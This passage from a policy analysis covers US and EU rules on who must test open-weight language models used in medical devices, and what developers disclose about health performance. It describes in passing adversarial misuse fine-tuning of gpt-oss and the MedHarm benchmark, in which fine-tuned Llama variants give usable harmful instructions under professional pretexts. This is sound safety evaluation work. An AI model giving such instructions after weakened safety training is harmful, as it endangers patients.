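The FDA doubts that developers will take part. In a question quoted by Innolitics, it asks what would make a voluntary file useful given their "limited incentive to disclose". A company that charges for access to its model gains customers if the file makes their submissions easier. Meta earns nothing directly when a manufacturer downloads Llama, so its incentive is weaker. Its lawyers might also worry that a list of supported medical uses would become evidence that Meta intended them.

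It is also unclear who should file for a model that anyone can download. Only Meta can describe the original training data and the failures it found internally, but it would have to write authorisation letters to manufacturers it has never dealt with. It could avoid this by publishing the information, which manufacturers could then cite without permission. A hosting company could file information about its own version control and logs. The fine-tuner is perhaps the most realistic candidate because it has customers to please and knows what it added, but its file would not cover what Meta did before.

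Confidentiality makes less sense for open weights. LexBlog notes that draft FDA guidance on a comparable file for drugs asks the holder to explain why the information is confidential, which Llama's developer could not do for its architecture because it is already public. Innolitics suggests that developers could compete for health customers by putting the information the FDA wants in their model cards, and this seems the better option for open weights. OpenAI has partly done this by including results on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, in the card for its gpt-oss models. For most open models, a confidential file would be useful mainly for the training data and the failures that developers prefer not to publish.

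### What the comments dispute

The docket closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies.

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, describes this as a lobbying campaign. The argument is convincing when a hospital lacks both the staff and the access to test a model. But relieving doctors of the duty does not settle how to divide it among Meta, the fine-tuner and the product manufacturer.

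The US Chamber of Commerce is a business federation that represents device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to judge how a device performs defined tasks under its intended use, rather than its general "competency". If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer would remain the natural party to do the testing, because it decides what those tasks are. The FDA is also considering whether to treat products for patients as riskier, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber objects to treating products as riskier simply because patients use them. It is right that a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment differs from one that changes a dose today, but that distinction gives little reason to treat the triage assistant as less risky, because its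 users may act on its advice at once.

An older dispute is whether the FDA needs new tools. After a 2024 advisory meeting, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. In a later consultation on monitoring AI devices, industry groups again pointed to existing controls, including the quality rule, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those controls apply to the manufacturer but do not make a model developer answer the manufacturer's questions, so AdvaMed's position is more convincing for a device maker's own software than for a model it downloaded.

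### When a developer or fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

A model developer can become more than a supplier through the claims it makes about its model. Meta offers Llama for general use, and knowing that some people build health products with it would probably not make Meta a device manufacturer. If Meta advertised a version for telling patients when to seek care, that version would have a medical intended use. A developer that sells its own health product takes on the manufacturer's duties if the product is a device. OpenAI, for example, makes both ChatGPT Health and the model in it, so it could not treat the model as another company's component.

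The fine-tuner is closer to being a device manufacturer because it trains the model for medicine. If it supplies weights to the triage assistant's manufacturer and makes no claims to anyone else, it looks like a component maker. But FDA registration rules also cover companies that make components, such as blood filters and dialysis tubing, that are ready for a health-related purpose and labelled for it. A fine-tuner that publishes a model labelled "ready to triage patients" resembles those companies. It could argue that weights do nothing without other software, but that argument is much weaker if it adds a chat window. It is also unclear whether the rules cover a free release, because the FDA's definition of commercial distribution refers to devices held or offered for sale.

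A fine-tuner hired to build the entire assistant to another company's specifications is also making a finished device, and both companies can have duties under the quality rule. A company that retrains the model inside a device already on the market may become a "remanufacturer", which the rule treats as a manufacturer, if the change significantly alters the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. A "research only" label will not reliably protect any of these companies, because the FDA can also consider how they promote and supply the model.

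## Whom EU law holds responsible

EU law, like US law, makes the product manufacturer prove that a medical device is safe and works, including the parts it bought or downloaded. The Medical Device Regulation does not require Meta or the fine-tuner to test anything while each supplies only a component. The EU AI Act, by contrast, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever that company is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But it requires most model developers only to provide documents, not to run tests. The manufacturer must still test the triage assistant before patients use it, though the AI Act's version of that duty starts only in August 2028 for medical devices.

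### What a model developer must document

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how the Commission applies the rules for such models, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 operations. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with about seven times that number, so Meta has the duties of a model provider.

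The table combines the general duties in the European Commission's online copy of the current *Article 53* with the extra duties that Article 55 imposes for the most capable models.

| Duty of the model developer | Does the open-source exemption remove it? | Does it require a health-specific test? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results | Yes | No, it covers whatever tests the developer ran |
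| Inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | No | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No | No |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks (most capable models only) | No | No specific test, though harm to public health can count as a systemic risk |

None of these duties requires a developer to check whether its model recognises a heart attack. If Meta knows that Llama misreads drug doses, it should say so in the information it gives companies that build on the model, but it has nothing to report if it never checked.

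The training summary could help the triage assistant's manufacturer more, since it may show which kinds of medical sources Meta used. But developers of models published before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may also omit training-data information that is no longer available or would be disproportionately hard to recover, provided they disclose and justify the omission.

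### Whether free weights count as open source

Article 53(2) exempts a developer from the two documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may ask for credit and may place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public. It loses the exemption if it allows only research use or makes very large companies obtain a separate licence.

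Llama 3.1 probably fails on that last point. Its licence requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for separate permission. A triage assistant's maker is unlikely to be that big, but the clause still counts against the licence as a whole. Meta also asks for contact details before a download, and the guidelines treat compulsory collection of personal data like a price unless it serves only security. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a better claim to the exemption because they use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

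Oddly, then, the manufacturer has a right to more information under the less open licence. But a developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations to qualify for the exemption, which narrows the difference. The main things an exempt developer can withhold are the details of where its training data came from and, from the authorities, the results of its own tests.

### Models above the systemic-risk threshold

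Developers have many more duties if their model carries *systemic risk*, the Act's label for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, even if the model has an open-source licence. According to the European Commission, these developers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

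The systemic-risk rules are the only part of the Act that requires model developers to run tests, and they fit medical errors badly. Harm to public health can count as a systemic risk, but only if the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. A model that tells someone with chest pain to wait usually does so because it is not capable enough. A developer could still decide that the same bad advice reaching millions of people is a systemic risk, but the Act doesn't specify a medical test to run.

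Many models that suit a hospital's own computers also fall below the threshold. Training Llama-3.1-8B took about a fourteenth of 10^25 operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which by the same arithmetic gives about 3.6 × 10^25. Meta therefore has to evaluate the large model, but not the small one. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, the guidelines do not count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as such techniques improve. It is already a poor proxy in health products, because wrong advice from a small model can do as much harm as wrong advice from a large one.

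The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments of that summer did not defer them. The Commission can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A recall would not reach the copies of open weights that manufacturers already hold. The right to complain is more useful to the triage assistant's manufacturer. If Meta withheld documentation it owed, the manufacturer could lodge a formal complaint with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

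### Why fine-tuning rarely creates a model provider

The Act does not specify how much a company must change a model to become the provider of a new one. In its guidelines, the Commission considers that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as many operations as the original training. For models like Llama, the Commission estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

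- Meta's original training: 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 × 10^23 operations
- The threshold, one third of that: about 2.4 × 10^23 operations
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of medical text, roughly 750 books: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million, or about 4.8 × 10^18 operations

The fine-tuner in this example is about 50,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train Llama on about 5 trillion tokens. If the company could neither find out nor estimate how much computing Meta had used, a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 operations would apply, and the company would still be about 7,000 times below it.

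Medical fine-tuners will therefore almost never be model providers under these guidelines. The Commission expects few companies to meet the threshold for now. It chose a relative threshold so that companies adapting small models would face the same test as those adapting large ones, which is reasonable for deciding who must document new training data. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to the effect on patients, because fine-tuning on 750 books is more than enough to change what a model recommends for chest pain.

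A lower threshold would not fix this. A fine-tuner that exceeded it would only have to document its own changes, follow copyright law and summarise the data it had added. It would have to evaluate the model only if the original model carried systemic risk. The manufacturer would learn something about the fine-tuner's data, but nobody would have to compare the model's medical answers before and after fine-tuning.

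### When a company becomes the provider of the product

The fine-tuner's position changes if it adds a component such as a user interface, because under Recital 97 of the Act the result is then an AI *system* and no longer only a model. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, lists three ways a company can take over the duties for a high-risk system that someone else first put on the market. The table applies them to triage.

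| What the company does | Its role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Passes on fine-tuned weights and nothing else | Supplier of a model; Article 25(1) does not apply |
| Adds a chat window and sells the result for triage under its own name | Provider of the system from the start |
| Turns another company's general chatbot into a triage product | Provider under Article 25(1)(c) |
| Substantially modifies a triage assistant that is already on sale | Provider under Article 25(1)(b) |
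| Puts its own name on another company's triage assistant | Provider under Article 25(1)(a), though a contract can divide the duties differently |

A fine-tuner can thus go from almost no duties under the Act to the heaviest ones by adding an interface and a medical purpose, regardless of how much computing it used.

When one company takes over in this way, the original provider loses that role for that system but has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus*, specified that help in July 2026. Under Article 25(2), it now includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring one company to help with another's tests.

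But Article 25(2) applies only to companies that supplied a system, so Meta has no duty under it for publishing weights alone. The seller of a general chatbot can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system. This takes only one sentence in the terms of sale, so a company planning to build a triage product on someone else's chatbot should read those terms first.

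### What the manufacturer must test

The triage assistant will probably fall into one of two classes under Rule 11, and both require an assessment by a notified body. That requirement also makes it a high-risk AI system, so its manufacturer will have the AI Act's high-risk duties as well as those in the Medical Device Regulation. The Regulation already requires the manufacturer to validate the software, evaluate the device clinically and monitor it after launch.

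The AI Act's main addition is in Article 9, which requires the manufacturer to test the system before launch against measures and probability thresholds it has already defined. For example, it might set the share of emergencies that the assistant may send to a lower level of care, and then run the test. Other articles cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer can include all this in the risk and quality systems it already runs under device law, so it does not need separate sets of files.

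The Act's data rules are hard to apply to downloaded models. Under Article 10, the training, validation and testing data for a high-risk system must meet quality criteria. If this covers Meta's original training data, the manufacturer cannot show that it complies, because it has never seen that data. It could argue that the rule covers only the data used to develop its own system, namely the medical text and the test cases. The Act does not settle which reading is correct. Either way, the manufacturer should choose its test cases carefully, because it controls that part of the data.

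Two changes in the Digital Omnibus make testing easier without requiring more of it. Article 4a lets model developers, manufacturers and deploying organisations process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could use this, with safeguards, to check whether the assistant serves patients of different ethnic origins equally well. Article 60 now lets manufacturers of AI medical devices, alone or with a hospital, test them in real-world conditions before launch, although device law on clinical studies still applies.

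One notified body is supposed to check everything in a single procedure. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says the Digital Omnibus did not change this procedure, but that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo warns that few bodies are qualified under all the relevant laws and that the technical standards are unfinished. If she is right, a manufacturer with its test results ready could still wait a long time for an assessment.

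These duties mostly do not apply to products outside device law. The wellness chatbot's manufacturer has to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the Act does not require the manufacturer to test how the chatbot responds to an overdose. The same is true of a note-writing tool that is not a device. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the Act's exclusion for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones, so a free triage assistant with public code needs the same tests as a paid one.

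### Dates, and a proposal that would move medical devices

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. For medical devices the delay was one year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models began |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties began |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for developers of older models, such as Llama 3.1 |
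| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |

Triage may be an exception to the 2028 date. Annex III lists uses of AI that are high-risk whether or not the product is a device, including triaging patients in emergency healthcare. An assistant that tells people at home how soon they need care could fit that description. Under the Digital Omnibus, a product that is high-risk both as a device and under Annex III follows the assessment procedure for devices, but the Omnibus does not specify which starting date applies. The manufacturer should plan for December 2027 unless the Commission confirms the later date.

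Products already on sale when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same product are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A manufacturer could therefore launch the triage assistant in early 2027, leave the design alone and avoid the Act's testing duties for years, though not those in the Medical Device Regulation. Replacing Llama with a newer model would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption gives manufacturers an incentive to keep using an outdated model.

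The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 1023, would reword Rule 11 and make a bigger change by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Almost none of the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section B. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes the move as an effective exemption from most of the Act's requirements. Team-NB instead expects that device law would absorb those requirements.

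The Omnibus negotiators faced the same choice. Parliament voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network, but MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the Council prevailed in keeping both sets of rules. Parliament is not due to vote on the proposal itself before early 2027, so medical devices remain directly under the Act for now.

The Digital Omnibus did move machinery to Section B, and it ordered the Commission to copy the main high-risk requirements into machinery law. The articles to be copied include those on quality management and monitoring but not Article 25. If medical devices were treated the same way, their manufacturers would keep their own testing duties but lose their legal right to help from suppliers.

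### Whether a developer of free weights owes an agreement

That claim rests mainly on Article 25(4). The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added the words "AI model" to the list of parts and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools or components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. That restriction predates the Omnibus, as Meyers and colleagues had already described it in November 2025.

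For a developer with a genuine open-source licence, the two rules seem to conflict. Article 53(2) exempts it from informing the companies that build on its model, but Article 25(4) requires it to agree in writing to inform some of them. The legislators did not explain this. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the final deal, the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the closing negotiations between the EU institutions. None of the Omnibus's 47 recitals, the introductory paragraphs that usually give a law's reasons, mentions these changes.

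The Act's wording favours the view that the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model owes an agreement under Article 25(4), and Meyers and colleagues read it this way. Article 53(2) removes two named duties, and this agreement is not one of them. Recital 104 describes the exemption as one from "transparency-related requirements". Recital 89 frees open-source suppliers from duties towards the companies that use their components, but does not extend this exemption to general-purpose models. Offering a model for public download also appears to count as supplying it, because the Act's definition of making a model available on the market covers supply "in return for payment or free of charge", and the Commission's guidelines include direct downloads.

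There are reasonable arguments on the other side. Legislators exempted open-source developers from informing builders because published weights and usage information were supposed to provide enough transparency, and a compulsory contract would partly undo that exemption. An agreement also requires the parties to know of each other, and Meta has no list of the manufacturers that use Llama. The Commission's summary of Article 25, which has no legal force, describes the duty as applying "except for open-source tools" and does not mention that models are different.

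Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) raises the further difficulty that extra contract terms could make an open model lose its exemption, which requires that users be able to use the model freely. The risk is real if the developer makes the agreement a condition of using the model, but much smaller if the developer publishes a standard agreement that device manufacturers can accept free of charge and that restricts nobody else. Manufacturers would also identify themselves by accepting, which would answer the objection about strangers.

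When a manufacturer builds a general-purpose model with freely downloadable weights into a high-risk device, the model's developer probably owes the agreement. No court has ruled on this, and the duty will not apply until the other high-risk duties do. The conflict hardly arises for Llama, because Meta's licence probably fails the open-source test under both articles.

Even on this reading, the article does not oblige Meta to run new tests. Meta might have to share the results of tests it had already run, because the agreement has to cover information, access and assistance. Meta could also argue that its licence and model card already amount to a written agreement, since anyone who has the weights has all the technical access they need. That argument is weak for Llama 3.1, because its licence does not commit Meta to providing any information or help.

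The triage assistant's manufacturer got its model from the fine-tuner, so the fine-tuner is the obvious company to sign the agreement. It is less clear whether Meta still "supplies" a model that another company has altered. The fine-tuner may be harder to penalise, because the new fines cover "providers and operators" and a company that only retrains weights may be neither.

The manufacturer, by contrast, is certainly a provider, and the duty to have an agreement binds both sides. If Meta never replies, the manufacturer could be in breach. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25, which may settle who has to sign. Meanwhile, the manufacturer can get the fine-tuner's signature, ask Meta in writing for the information it needs, and keep a record of the answer.

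## What open-weight developers test and disclose before release

Health testing before a model's release is largely voluntary in the EU and the US. Meta published no separate health results for Llama 3.1. Google and OpenAI have published more for two other open-weight models, Google's medical model MedGemma and OpenAI's general model gpt-oss.

| | MedGemma 1 (2025) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
|---|---|---|
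| Health tests | Medical exams, and questions about images and patient records | HealthBench, a test of health conversations |
| Example score | 87.7% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam (27-billion-parameter text version) | 57.6% on HealthBench |
| Safety after further fine-tuning | No result in the model card | Tested only for deliberate misuse in biology, chemistry and hacking |
| Limits on medical use | Builders must seek regulatory authorisation where it applies | OpenAI does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, but the licence does not forbid this |
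| Left to the builder | Validation for its own use, with representative and unpublished data | Extra safeguards around the model |

### MedGemma, a model made for medicine

Google made the first MedGemma models by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical text and images, so it was both the original developer and the fine-tuner. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* reports results on more than 22 datasets. Some of the scores are based on very little data. The 27-billion-parameter text version scored 84% on AfriMed-QA, a set of African medical questions, but Google used only 25 questions, so each one is worth four percentage points. The version that also reads images answered 90.5% of questions about patient records correctly, but the records were simulated and covered only 19 patients.

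Google discloses more about its training data than Meta does. It names many public datasets and describes private ones, such as skin images from a remote dermatology service in Colombia. The builder of a skin-screening tool could use these details to look for patient groups the data may have missed.

The safety results are harder to use. Google lists four areas that it tested, including "general medical harms", which covers the quality of medical information. It names only the other three when it reports safe performance, and it reports "minimal policy violations" overall without giving figures. The omission may be a mistake, although it also appears in Google's card for the January 2026 version, which another user reposted with the model on Hugging Face as *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*. A manufacturer therefore cannot tell how often the model gave harmful medical advice, or what Google counted as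 harmful.

Google neither evaluated nor optimised MedGemma 1 for multi-turn conversations, which is the model's main limitation for a triage assistant. Triage usually depends on follow-up questions, so a manufacturer that chose this model would be using it in a way Google had not tested. Google also warns that medical training may have made the model more sensitive than Gemma 3 to prompt wording, and that its safety tests were mainly in English.

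After release, Google also found that a token missing from the small model's vocabulary had slightly worsened its performance on tasks that combine images and text. Google published a corrected version on 9 July 2025, seven weeks after launch.

### MedGemma 2

MedGemma 2, the newest version, dates from 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) describes it as a model for building clinical tools on servers or offline devices. It can search a patient's records, write code that calculates a clinical score, and cite the guideline passages it used.

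自由時報's *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, gives Google's main results for MedGemma 2. On MedAgentBench, which tests tasks such as searching records and handling medical orders, the large version succeeded 86.3% of the time and the small one 53.3%. On a test of clinical formulas, they scored 72.8% and 59.1%. The small version scored 82.3% on the MedQA exam, up from 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). A builder who looked only at the exam score would probably expect too much of the small version in a clinic.

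The small version also comes in a compressed form that needs only 4 to 5 gigabytes of memory and runs on a phone. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google has published no accuracy scores for that form. A clinic that installs it would have to run its own tests.

Google tells health organisations to fine-tune, validate and safety-test MedGemma for their own purpose. 自由時報 reports that the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is already using MedGemma and other open Google models to develop and evaluate an outpatient triage tool.

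### How HealthBench works

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on HealthBench, a public benchmark it built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, explains that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations doctors had listed. Others came from doctors' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches.

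Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or health professional, and the tested model writes the next reply. Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria in all for judging these replies, which add points for good content and subtract them for harmful content. A second language model checks which criteria each reply meets. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn, and the benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

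Suppose a patient writes that she has had pressure in her chest for an hour. In this invented example, a reply can earn 20 points:

- 10 for telling her to call an ambulance now
- 6 for explaining the possible causes accurately
- 4 for using plain language

A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance but does nothing else well gets 10 points, or 50%. A clear and accurate explanation that never mentions an ambulance also gets 50%, even though the user could die as a result.

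OpenAI's overall scores have the same weakness. At the highest reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6% and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, they scored 30.0% and 10.8%. The triage assistant's manufacturer would learn more from HealthBench Consensus, which has 34 criteria that several doctors validated for critical behaviour, such as sending people to emergency care. The models scored 89.9% and 82.6% on it. Raising the large model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its overall score by almost five points, but its Consensus score went from 90.6% to 89.9%. A setting that improves answers on average may therefore not improve how the model handles emergencies.

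A good HealthBench score is a reasonable basis for choosing between models, but it is weak evidence about a triage product because OpenAI ran the test with the model's default instructions and without the manufacturer's guidelines or filters. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench across repeated attempts was a third lower than the average, and that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Newer models score higher overall, but only separate results for emergencies would show whether they now handle them reliably.

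The manufacturer can get those results itself, since both the benchmark and the weights are public. It should also test the model on its own unpublished cases, in case the model was trained on the public ones. OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That benchmark covers clinicians' tasks, so it suits the note-writing tool better than an assistant for patients.

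### Chinese models and tests by rivals

Developers of open-weight models can also test each other's models. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), from the Chinese company Baichuan, compares the company's medical model on HealthBench with gpt-oss-120b and four general Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2). Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on the hardest conversations, above the 30.0 that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b but below the 46.2 scored by GPT-5, a hosted model.

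Baichuan's researchers also compared answers and found that gpt-oss-120b had missed risks such as hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). This is more useful to a manufacturer than a five-point difference, because the manufacturer can write a test for that fault. Baichuan had an obvious interest in finding faults in a competitor's model, but anyone with the weights can repeat the comparison.

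A manufacturer that prefers DeepSeek-R1 can therefore start from the health scores reported by a rival developer, Baichuan. R1's MIT licence gives the manufacturer little direction, because it is a short standard text that disclaims all warranties and has no special rules for medicine. Newer Chinese models have appeared since Baichuan's comparison, and a score for Qwen3 is weak evidence about a Qwen 4 model.

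### Misuse tests and ordinary fine-tuning

OpenAI tested what attackers could achieve by retraining gpt-oss-120b. Its staff trained the model to be more capable in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" capability in those fields.

That test covers deliberate misuse, but a medical fine-tuner is more likely to weaken the model's emergency advice by accident. Google encourages builders to fine-tune MedGemma. The model card shows how extra training affects accuracy on chest X-ray reports, but it gives no safety results after such training.

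Developers could adapt OpenAI's method fairly easily by training the model on a common public set of medical questions, then repeating the health and safety tests. The result would not hold for every fine-tuner's data, but it would show whether the model stays cautious after typical medical training.

### What the licences forbid

Google attaches many more conditions to MedGemma than OpenAI does to gpt-oss. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must pass on the use restrictions and, where required, seek authorisation from health regulators. The terms also prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. Like Meta, Google supplies the model "as is" and requires the builder to cover Google against certain claims, including those over injuries that result from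 the builder's use.

An unusual clause lets Google end the licence if it reasonably concludes that a regulator may see Google as the device's manufacturer, even if the device maker has broken no rule. The device maker must then delete every copy of the model, including its own fine-tuned versions. A device maker that chose open weights so that no vendor could withdraw the model should take legal advice on this clause before starting.

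The rules on triage are also unclear. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bans automated decisions in fields that affect people's rights or well-being, and gives healthcare as an example. The ban is in a list of misleading content, so it may be narrower than its wording suggests. Elsewhere, Google names triage as a possible use of MedGemma. An assistant that advises patients with no nurse involved might still break the policy, so its manufacturer should ask Google for a written answer.

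OpenAI's terms are much simpler. It released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a two-sentence usage policy whose only obligation is to "comply with all applicable law" (*Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*). In the model card, OpenAI adds that the models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease", but the licence does not make this a condition of use.

### What "not for clinical use" achieves

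Google states in a disclaimer that it does not intend MedGemma's outputs to directly inform diagnosis, treatment or patient management. Yet its *Frequently asked questions* recommends Google's open-weight models for medical devices that need strict control over changes. These positions are compatible if the disclaimer applies to the model as downloaded, and a builder may use the model in care after adapting and testing it. On that reading, the disclaimer is mainly an instruction to the builder to test the model.

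The warning is fair, and it may affect legal duties. It supports a developer's argument that it never intended the model as a medical device, and it makes it harder for a builder to claim ignorance, though a court may give it less weight than the developer hopes. But a builder can't tell from the warning whether the model recognises heart attacks, because a developer can attach the same sentence whether or not it does.

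Specific disclosed limitations are more useful because a manufacturer can test for each one. Google did not evaluate MedGemma 1 in long conversations, so the manufacturer could try one in which the patient mentions chest pain at the start and then talks about something else. Google also used mainly English prompts, so a hospital with Thai-speaking patients knows it needs tests in Thai.

Google also has few ways to enforce its restrictions. To download MedGemma from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, users must log in and accept the terms. But according to Google's *MedGemma model card*, the site processes requests immediately, which leaves no time to check what anyone plans to build. The reposted copy of MedGemma 1.5 shows how easily weights move to other accounts. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot switch off a copy on a hospital's own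 computers. It could sue a builder for breaking the terms, but only if it learned of the breach.

### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that they cannot foresee every product. Google tells builders that they are responsible for evaluating its models on their own data and tasks, and OpenAI points out that other organisations will make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe. This is right for finished products, since Google cannot test a product that has not been built yet.

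The argument is weaker for failures that would matter in almost any health product, such as missing a heart attack or misreading a dose. Google and OpenAI already run some medical tests, so they could also test for these failures and publish the results. Builders have made more than 1,000 models from the MedGemma family. If Google ran one good test before release, many of those builders could avoid repeating it, and Google could correct a fault before it spread to their products.

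Developers can also argue that open weights let outsiders test a model more deeply than they could if it were hosted. Baichuan's comparison shows that some outsiders do test other companies' models. But they usually test after release, and they tend to choose well-known models. A manufacturer using a little-known medical version of Llama-3.1-8B may find no outside tests of it.

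## Testing again after fine-tuning

A fine-tuner should not rely on the developer's safety results, because medical training can weaken a model's refusals and change its clinical judgement. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. The developer's results are still useful as a baseline, but the effect of fine-tuning varies so much between medical models that each fine-tuner has to measure it in its own model.

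### Harmful requests before and after medical training

The largest losses appear on MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used it to test 15 models in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. Language models drafted the queries, and reviewers with medical backgrounds removed or rewrote the unsuitable ones. The queries cover ten kinds of harm, including poisoning and deliberate overdose, and about 40% use a professional or forensic pretext. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer contained anything unsafe and whether it gave instructions concrete enough to follow.

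The results for Llama 3.1 show how much depends on the fine-tuner. Meta publishes a raw version, which only continues text, and an Instruct version, which it trained further to hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests.

| Model | Starting point | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Raw Llama | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Instruct version | 4.8% | 4.0% |
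| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Raw Llama | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Instruct version | 61.2% | 47.5% |

A manufacturer that used Meta's 1.6% as an estimate for UltraMedical would underestimate the rate by a factor of almost 40. But medical fine-tuning does not always cause such a large increase. The rate for another medical version of the same Instruct model rose only to 4.8%.

Aloe's builders, by contrast, started from the raw version, which gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of the queries, and their training made the model safer. Li and colleagues credit the safety examples that the builders mixed into the medical data. Aloe is still much less safe than Meta's Instruct version, which a manufacturer could have downloaded instead. A fine-tuner that starts from raw weights therefore needs to compare its model with both the raw and Instruct versions.

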